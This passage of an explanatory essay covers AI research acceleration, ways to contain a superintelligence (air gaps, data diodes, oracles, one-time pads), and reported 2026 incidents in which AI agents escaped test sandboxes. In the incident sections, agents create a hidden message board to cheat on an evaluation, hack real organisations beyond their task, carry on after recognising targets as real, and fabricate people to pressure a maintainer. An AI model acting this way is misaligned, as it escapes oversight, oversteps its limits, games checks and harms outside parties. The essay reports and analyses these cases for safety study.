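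### Where the model could be wrong

The ceiling of 9 comes from choosing 0.9 and 0.1, and nobody has measured a human scientist at 0.1. Luuk also tried an agent at 0.009, which raises the ceiling to 100, and the superintelligent agent was then about 55 times as fast in the physical scenario. We don't know whether people are closer to 0.1 or to 0.009, and we can't find out from the simulation.

In the model, a perfectly intelligent agent always chooses the best hypothesis from a pool it is given. It never thinks of a new hypothesis, and a result on one never changes its estimate of another. All the agents, including the nearly random one, end up with about the same set of improvements, but the more intelligent ones get there sooner. People who expect a fast takeoff, however, generally believe that a superintelligence would find technologies humans would never have reached, or a much shorter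 route to the ones they would. Luuk answers that extra sophistication could add little, because even an agent that always chose perfectly was only slightly faster than the superintelligent one. But that agent could only choose from the pool, so the comparison doesn't show what an agent that could add to the pool would do.

Another assumption is that a test takes the same time and resources whoever runs it. A good experimenter may find an easier substitute, test several ideas at once, or stop a hopeless experiment early. Luuk calls this the model's strongest assumption, and argues that a new method would itself need testing before anyone could trust it. That is true of the method's first use, but if it then made a hundred later tests ten times quicker, the time spent checking it would soon be small compared with the time saved. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation doesn't capture this.

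Each simulated agent runs one test at a time, whereas an AI could run as many copies of itself as its computers allowed and direct many laboratories at once. Suppose again that one hypothesis in twenty is useful. A single random test succeeds 5 percent of the time, but twenty laboratories testing different ideas would have roughly a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Extra laboratories can therefore replace some intelligence. They would also help a clever agent, which could confirm several useful ideas at once as long as none depended on another. The minimum time would then depend on the longest chain of experiments that must be done in order, which could be much shorter than the full list.

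Luuk discusses this possibility but doesn't simulate it. He replies that parallel work gives more results per month but doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a month, or remove the need to see one result before designing the next. He adds that it requires many laboratories, which an AI would have to be given or somehow obtain. Both replies seem right, but together they make the protection depend less on the laws of nature and more on the people who own the laboratories, because the number of experiments an AI can run at once depends on who gives it access.

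Luuk concedes that purely digital domains are different, because an AI can test ideas there at the speed of a computer. If it could also get decisive control through a network, such as by moving money or changing settings on someone else's servers, every step might be fast. Luuk proposes to "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or a second person for important actions. Companies have commercial reasons to resist this, since approval steps make an AI less convenient.

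### What AI has done to the pace of research

AI research is mostly digital, so experiments give the least protection at the first step, the arrival of a superintelligence. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well AI chooses experiments. It gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

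Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it matched their score in less than half the computing time, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then.

This is close to what Luuk means by intelligence, but Jaffe and Sherburn count hours of computing instead of the number of tests, so a model also gets credit for choosing experiments that need less computing. If the trend lasted another year, the best model would be about 37 times as efficient as the experts. In Luuk's terms, either human experts would have to be much further from perfect than 0.1, or clever experimenters would have to be able to design tests that need less computing. Other results in the study suggest a third possibility, that the model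 needs fewer tests because it can guess how they will turn out. When asked to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the limit set by random noise.

The final results improved much more slowly. The models' improvement over a naive solution, relative to the experts' improvement, doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models are getting better at matching experts faster than they are getting better at surpassing them. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the human experts' submissions, so the problems may not have required invention. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

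Choosing a good question may be harder for AI than designing a good experiment. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed political science studies that were better than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

The evidence on whole laboratories is messier. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to make a training program run as fast as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 had made it run in eight. METR also studied Anthropic itself for eleven weeks. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and that AI assistance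 accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

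### Explosion or bottleneck

Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, with each better AI speeding up work on the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, now also expects faster progress than it did before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that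 AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75 percent. The forecasters overestimated progress on benchmarks and, more recently, underestimated AI's effect on research.

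Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. They reject the idea that a superintelligence would overcome such bottlenecks. They also doubt that the recent speed-up is much evidence of progress on open-ended work, where they see AI falling further behind its performance on tasks with checkable answers. In their trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

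The two camps disagree less about physical power than they seem to. Nearly all the evidence behind the 2027 forecasts concerns software, and AI that could do every office job would still have to get things built. AI research could speed up as sharply as Lifland and colleagues expect while a new weapon or factory still takes months or years. Kapoor and colleagues mostly describe how fast willing organisations adopt a useful tool. A rogue AI wouldn't need an organisation's approval to act, but its experiments would still have to work.

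People can also remove bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, ask how to make clinical trials faster, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations and rethinking the rules. Faster trials would benefit patients enormously. But if people learned to replace a year of physical testing with a week of simulation, and built automated laboratories to do most of the rest, an AI that got into those laboratories could work just as fast.

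## Can a superintelligence be sealed off from the world?

An AI cannot misuse an automated laboratory it cannot reach. Containment is an attempt to put everything out of the AI's reach at once, by running it in a closed system and letting out only its answers. Many AI safety researchers gave up on the idea more than a decade ago, partly because in role-playing games where one person played a boxed AI and another played its guard, the guard sometimes let the AI out. Some security engineers have since taken it up again. They are used to working with defences that are imperfect but still worth having.

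### How to build a box

Suppose a company has a very capable AI that designs medicines, and wants the designs without giving the AI any other influence over the world. The company would first buy computers for this AI alone, because on shared machines only software separates one customer's programs from another's, and software has flaws. It would then put the servers in a guarded building and remove any parts the job doesn't require, such as wireless chips.

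The next barrier is an air gap, meaning that no cable or radio link joins these servers to any other network. Somebody carries in new data on a disk. This stops anything that has to travel over the internet, but the disk is still a slow connection. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant even though the plant's control systems had an air gap.

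Computers also give off heat, sound and radio waves, and they draw more power when they work harder. A nearby receiver could in principle read information from these signals. The company can therefore build the server room as a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and smooth out the power supply.

The AI's answers can be sent out through a data diode, a link that carries information in one direction only. Typically it has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending a signal back. An AI behind an outgoing diode can put answers on a screen but can't receive replies from the people who read them. The protection comes from missing hardware rather than from software that the AI might defeat. A second diode pointing inwards could bring in new questions, but the two together form an ordinary two-way link, so somebody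 has to control what passes through at least one of them.

Finally, the company can limit how much information each answer carries. A page of English carries a few thousand bits. The company could instead allow only a yes or no, which carries one bit, or make the AI choose from a fixed list. A choice among 1,000 known molecules, for example, carries about ten bits.

Engineers already know how to build most of this. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for data centres that run finished AI models. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes to make information flow one way. It also relies on mathematical proof, called formal verification, that the rules for exchanging data between parts meet their specification. Each component has as few features as possible. RAND thinks companies could build such centres today with proven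 technology. But it accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry make them unsuitable for most customers, so it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND's purpose was to protect AI models from foreign governments that want to steal or manipulate them, and security against spies doesn't necessarily contain an AI. Some of the protection does serve both purposes, since a link too slow for a thief to copy the model through is also too slow for the model to send out a copy of itself. A large model might take up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At 1,000 bits a second, sending a full copy would take about 250 years, but sending a short message asking someone for help would take about five seconds. Slow links are therefore much better at keeping the AI's own program inside than at limiting its influence outside, and instructions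 for building a new AI elsewhere might be far shorter than the AI itself.

### An AI that only answers questions

In a 2012 paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracles, AIs that act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

An AI's answers are useful only if people act on them, and acting on them lets the AI affect the world. The medicine company could make its AI harmless by locking it away and reading nothing, but then it would have wasted its money. Once the company reads a design and makes the molecule, something the AI chose is outside the box, and perhaps inside patients. Better walls don't prevent this, because the company lets the answers out on purpose.

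The trade-off is worse when the answer is harder for people to check. Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. If an AI finds the two prime factors of a huge number, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer. If it proves a theorem in a suitable formal language, a small and well-tested program can check every step, and the operators could let out only the program's result. They would learn that the theorem is true without reading anything the AI had written. A new medicine is harder to check, since trials mostly find the effects that people look for. A plan for reorganising a country's economy is harder still, and many of the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence have answers that are about this hard to check.

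Even an AI limited to yes-or-no answers can convey a lot of information if it is asked enough questions. Twenty answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, and a hundred can pick out one of about 10³⁰. The operators could wipe the AI's memory after each question to make it harder to spread a plan over many answers. But an AI with stable aims might still choose each answer to serve the same goal.

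### Could a checker clear the AI before it runs?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no general method can determine from an AI's program whether it would do harm if allowed to act freely. A developer might hope to use such a check instead of confining the AI. The paper, published in a journal in 2021, is probably the best-known attempt to prove containment impossible.

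The argument builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. If a program could always predict this correctly, somebody could write a second program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite, for example by running forever if it is predicted to finish. The prediction about the second program would then be wrong, so no program can predict correctly in every case.

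Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Assume that a checker exists which, for any program and any input, correctly tells whether running the program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs on an isolated computer, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms humans.
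4. HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T finishes.
5. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since this would work for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. So the checker can't exist.

The argument is extended from all programs to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and takes the state of the world as its input.

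The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Its definition of containment requires a control that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". Those last words demand that the control never stop a harmless program. A guard who may turn people away when in doubt has a much easier job:

| Test | Stops every harmful program | Allows every harmless one | Can it exist? |
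|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuses everything | Yes | No | Yes, but it is useless |
| Approves only what it can prove harmless | Yes | No | Yes, given an exact definition of harm |

Programmers routinely use cautious tests. Many programming languages come with a checker that rejects any program it can't show to be free of certain errors. Some of the rejected programs would have run fine, and the programmer rewrites them in a form the checker can verify.

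The paper's own example, the busy beaver, also shows that people can sometimes answer particular cases of a question that has no general solution. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols on a blank tape as any program of its size can before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record holder among programs with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others of that size remained unsolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state case and proved that the record could not be beaten. But the work took decades for programs small enough to fit on an index card, and the six-state record at the time of the paper was more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

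Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that it can't work for a machine that people want to use against epidemics, poverty and climate change, because such a machine has to take in information about the whole messy world. This is a good objection, but it is a prediction rather than a mathematical result. It predicts that a cautious test would reject nearly everything worth having, which is the same trade-off as with the oracle. Another obstacle is that the proof simply assumes an instruction that harms humans, and nobody knows how to define "harms humans" precisely enough for a checker to look for it in a medicine or an economic plan. It is more realistic to check narrower properties, such as whether a program ever tries to open a network connection.

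The argument also has limited force against physical barriers. Its proof relies on a sealed computer being harmless, because in step 2 T can't hurt anyone while it runs in isolation. And a wall can work without anyone predicting what the program behind it will do. The result applies just as much to motivation control. A related theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice shows that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. Having good aims is presumably such a property, so anyone who gives up on containment for this reason should also give up on proving arbitrary AIs friendly.

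Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that people run billions of programs every day without any guarantee that one of them won't start a nuclear war, and feel safe for practical purposes. They doubt that people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. That seems right, since a superintelligence, unlike an ordinary program, might search for cases that its makers overlooked.

### Limits that bind any intelligence

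Other researchers argue for barriers based on the limits of mathematics and physics. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that people can build reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, in a 2025 RAND report that they summarise in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They reason that a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of computation, information and physics, so a barrier that rests directly on one of those laws should hold however clever the attacker is.

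Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four components that security engineers already use. Primitives are building blocks grounded in physics or mathematics, such as a string of truly random numbers or a metal shell that blocks radio waves. Protocols define how the primitives fit together, for example how two people use those random numbers to hide a message. Practices are the habits and constraints that keep a protocol usable, such as how often the staff replace a key. A threat model describes exactly what the attacker can do. Engineers only call a lock secure against an attacker with certain abilities, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to treat superintelligence the same way.

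In one example, an AI called AIvan tries to read a message between two people, Alice and Bob. They add more defenses as they assume AIvan is capable of more, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. They move their keys offline, put up Faraday shielding to block stray signals, and adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. As a last resort, they encrypt the message with a truly random one-time pad.

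Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe their aim as "not invulnerability, but deliberate cost imposition". Each layer forces AIvan to spend more time, energy or computing power and makes it more likely that somebody notices, but they don't promise that AIvan will fail. For similar reasons, they suggest requiring several people to approve an action, since an AI might try to persuade the people who hold the keys.

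The example shows which layers depend on the attacker's intelligence. Keeping keys offline works only if nobody makes a mistake, and a cleverer attacker will find more of the mistakes, but extra intelligence doesn't help at all in breaking the one-time pad. Reading one message falls far short of taking over the world, though, and Alice and Bob know AIvan is there, whereas a real defender might not know about the attacker.

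Some sceptics about AI risk have argued that the difficulty of many computing problems would keep any AI weak. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this overlooks the extra resources an AI could use and the large rewards that can follow from a small advantage in intelligence. The reply is persuasive for most practical tasks, because an approximate answer is good enough. Finding the shortest route for a lorry that has to visit 1,000 shops is extremely hard, but a logistics company is happy with a route that is one percent longer, and computers find those easily. Cryptography is one of the few areas where a nearly correct answer is usually worthless. A key with a few wrong digits doesn't work, and the defender chooses the problem that the attacker has to solve. So complexity may do little to limit an AI's general abilities but still prevent it from breaking a particular cryptographic system.

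### A lock that intelligence can't open

Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob either to open a gate (1) or to keep it shut (0). The two of them met last week and tossed a coin in private. If it came up heads, Alice sends the opposite of what she means. AIvan intercepts a 1. This means "open" if the coin came up tails and "shut" if it came up heads, and both were equally likely, so AIvan knows exactly as much as before. A longer message needs a fresh coin toss for every bit. If m is the message and c is the text that AIvan intercepts, then

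P(m | c) = P(m),

so seeing the coded text doesn't change the probability of any message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s. An AI with unlimited time and computing power could try every key, but it would then have a list of every possible message of that length and no way to tell which one Alice sent.

The guarantee holds only if the tosses are truly random, Alice and Bob keep them secret and never reuse them, and there are as many tosses as there are bits in all their messages. The pad also doesn't protect the message before Alice encodes it or after Bob decodes it, so an AI that can see Bob's screen can read the message without breaking the encryption. The pad doesn't stop AIvan from altering the message on the way either, but mathematicians have a comparably strong check against tampering that uses up some more of the shared randomness.

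A power company could meet these conditions by sending a disk of random numbers to each of its control rooms. A website can't deliver a disk to everyone who might visit it, so nearly all encryption on the internet uses short keys, and its security rests on the belief that certain mathematical problems are hard. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If a trillion computers each tried a trillion keys a second, they would take more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all, and a superintelligence couldn't do much about that. But it might find a shortcut that avoids this search. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, perhaps the most famous open question in computer science. People trust that these problems are hard mainly because clever mathematicians have tried for years to solve them and failed. That is weaker evidence when the attacker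 is much cleverer than those mathematicians.

### What AI found in late 2026

AI has begun to test how far encryption can be trusted. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several cryptographers a set of results on lattice cryptography, the leading type of post-quantum encryption. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the security of the encryption depends on how hard it is to solve certain problems about such grids. Some schemes use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption faster. Others use unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give an attacker fewer patterns to exploit.

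According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, the main finding is a way for a quantum computer to exploit those patterns. For a fixed number of components, the attack time grows as

n^(O(log n)),

where n measures the size of each component. Cryptographers had believed that the time grew much faster than this. Leaving out constants, take n raised to the power log₂ n. When n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, this rises from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. A time that grows as 2ⁿ would rise from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. The larger the components, the more the attack gains on older methods.

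However, the constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the American standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number of about 300 digits. The two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also keep n at 256 and add components for extra security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises anyone already using them to do nothing for now, because the risk of making a mistake while rushing to change keys is greater. Most web browsers already support ML-KEM, and messaging services such as Signal include it in their designs. Ryan expects that working out what the results mean for the standards will take weeks or months, and considers NIST, the agency that sets them, best equipped to do it.

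CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, though it doesn't know whether the improvements will matter at the sizes in use. The same results also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, since Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. AI therefore weakened the theoretical support for one kind of cryptography and strengthened it for another, as one would expect if the underlying problems differ in difficulty and nobody had looked hard enough to find out.

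OpenAI refuted another assumption outright, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Computer scientists had never proved it, but many had built further results on it. CIRG mentions that researchers have already used the refutation to design slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, this time with ordinary computers.

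The most practically important discoveries may be ones the public hasn't seen. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three American agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies added that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The government hasn't revealed which kinds of encryption it means (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). On the same day, the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster. This surprised the security writer Bruce Schneier, because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new (Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). CIRG also recommends continuing the move, on the grounds that a quantum computer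 could break the older systems with far less effort than the new lattice attack requires.

For Alice and Bob, the lesson is that their layers are of very different kinds:

| Layer | Why it should hold | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Proof that the coded text reveals nothing about what the message says | Random, secret keys that nobody reuses |
| Post-quantum encryption | Nobody has found a practical attack | No such attack existing |
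| Faraday shielding | Well-tested physics | Closed doors, and no undiscovered physics that matters |
| Offline keys | No network path to them | The people who handle them |

For anyone who must rely on unproved cryptography, CIRG suggests combining two schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a scheme that fails. This is sensible, but engineers have to know that a scheme has failed before they can replace it. The AI systems that found these weaknesses in 2026 were working for companies that reported them. A rogue superintelligence would have good reason to keep its discoveries secret, so its opponents might keep trusting a code for months after it had stopped protecting them. Against such an attacker, control rooms and weapons are better protected by couriers and one-time pads, or by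 having no remote connection at all, though both options are slow and expensive.

### Past failures, and how much there is to protect

The critics of RAND's extinction study also doubt its safeguards. They object first that people have already got past most of them. Stuxnet, for example, crossed an air gap. An insider can open a Faraday cage or hand over a key, and an AI may need very little bandwidth to do harm. The critics argue that if human attackers can defeat a safeguard, nobody should expect it to stop a superintelligence.

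This is a strong argument against trusting any one of these barriers, and AI agents much weaker than a superintelligence have already escaped test environments. It is less conclusive against several barriers together. Stuxnet was an elaborate operation, which most experts attribute to two governments, and it slowed the Iranian programme but did not end it. Investigators also found the worm and analysed it, and detection of this kind is much of what Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope for. But the damage came before the discovery, and being discovered afterwards may not matter to an AI that needs to succeed only once.

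The critics also think the approach needs more time than people may have. Engineers would have to test safeguards again and again as AI improved, which could take years. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence within weeks, they would have tested the safeguards only on much weaker systems. RAND's researchers seem to share some of this worry. Their *Planning and Preparedness* asks which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system, and concludes that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

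The most serious objection may be that there is too much infrastructure to protect. Alice and Bob have only one message to protect, but an AI that wanted to frighten governments into surrender could exploit whichever target had the worst defences: nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, water supplies, food, power stations or networked cars. The critics doubt that anyone could surround all of these with layers of careful people, or that governments would pay for it while many officials don't take the danger seriously. An AI could also bypass the defences by inventing a new kind of weapon.

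Even so, the critics would like the approach to work, because a defence around the target would also protect against an AI that a criminal had stolen or that a careless company had never sealed in. Sealing the AI in is cheaper, since a country might have a few dozen data centres able to run the most advanced systems but many thousands of waterworks. It could also be ready sooner, because security engineers could start on a sealed data centre now. In August 2026, RAND recommended that they begin with detailed designs and prototypes.

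## What have real escapes from test environments shown?

By the time RAND recommended prototypes of sealed data centres, AI agents had already escaped from several test environments that their operators believed were closed. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through many steps without supervision. Before releasing an agent, AI companies test how well it can hack. They usually do this in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that is supposed to stop the agent from affecting anything outside it. They also switch off many of the public version's safeguards to measure everything the model can do.

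Each of these sandboxes had some route to the internet, whether or not its operators knew about it, and none had the air gaps and one-way links of a properly sealed system. The escapes are therefore good evidence about the containment that companies use, but weak evidence about the best containment anyone could build.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which requires an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used to reach the flag, but the test's designers hadn't realised this.

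The trouble began two months earlier, during training, when an agent left a note for other agents on 12 May on a shared service that supplied them with software. Over the next few weeks, agents turned the service into a message board and a route to the internet, although OpenAI had given many of them neither internet access nor any way to communicate. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled the later security problems didn't understand its significance. When the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, engineers closed some of the holes and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests. On 8 July, the day the rebuilding finished, agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet.

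Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its internal messaging system. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

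The agents seem mainly to have been trying to cheat. Within hours of setting up the new board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read about the test online and expected the scorer to check how they got the flag too, so they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, and OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

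One agent saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but took a different agent's "GO" message, which came with a six-minute deadline, as authorization and went ahead.

OpenAI blames several things, including training that rewarded some cheating and agents that kept working on hopeless tasks. It also admits that a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests. That system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

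### Tests with the internet left on

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each run, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

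The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. The code stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials Mythos 5 took and used. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The third model, which Anthropic had not released, broke into a real company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

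Anthropic first called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more of the blame on the models, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The second account is more convincing, because a false belief can explain why Opus 4.7 started its attack but not why it continued after recognising that the system was real.

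On 6 August, Meta confirmed a similar case to Fortune (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems. Irregular, which had worked on this test too, said in a statement carried by The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* that the cause was the same one Anthropic had disclosed. The extent of the harm is unclear. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that Meta has not named the company or said whether the model exposed any data.

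On the same day, the security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped from a test of its defensive skills. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that the model got online, copied the test's answer key and read the solution. It didn't hack anyone, but Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so Moonshot can't add monitoring to every copy.

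### The UK institute's two studies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents attempt a hacking challenge on simulated company networks. It deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two such networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organisations.

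Nine of the 10 runs came from Mythos 5, which attempted 43, and one came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempted 35. The other five models did nothing of the kind in their 44 combined runs. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and reused.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance. The agents never tried to break out of the sandbox into AISI's own systems. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs faulty instructions made the challenge look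 impossible without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI's second study, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), measured hacking skill. Both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, had never taken over the network.

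The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. An alert security team might have stopped them. But the agents at OpenAI also worked for days without anyone stopping them, so a network without active defenders is more realistic than it sounds.

### A question about medical spending

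All of those agents had been given hacking or security tasks, so it's not very surprising that some of them hacked the wrong thing. The Australian case is more worrying because it began with a research task. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept any access.

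OpenAI documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of old runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, which runs the portal, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The incident may also have affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

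### How governments responded

Australia set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by government agencies, and plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. In the United States, members of Congress demanded testimony and stricter oversight, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents.

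The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and that these tests count as research. If they are right, the law would not cover the stage of development at which nearly all the known escapes happened.

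Investigations and fines may make companies more careful, but they work over months. The agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and controlled several groups of them by the next day. Only the companies and their victims could have stopped an attack that quickly, and they were often slow to notice:

| Case | Start | First noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
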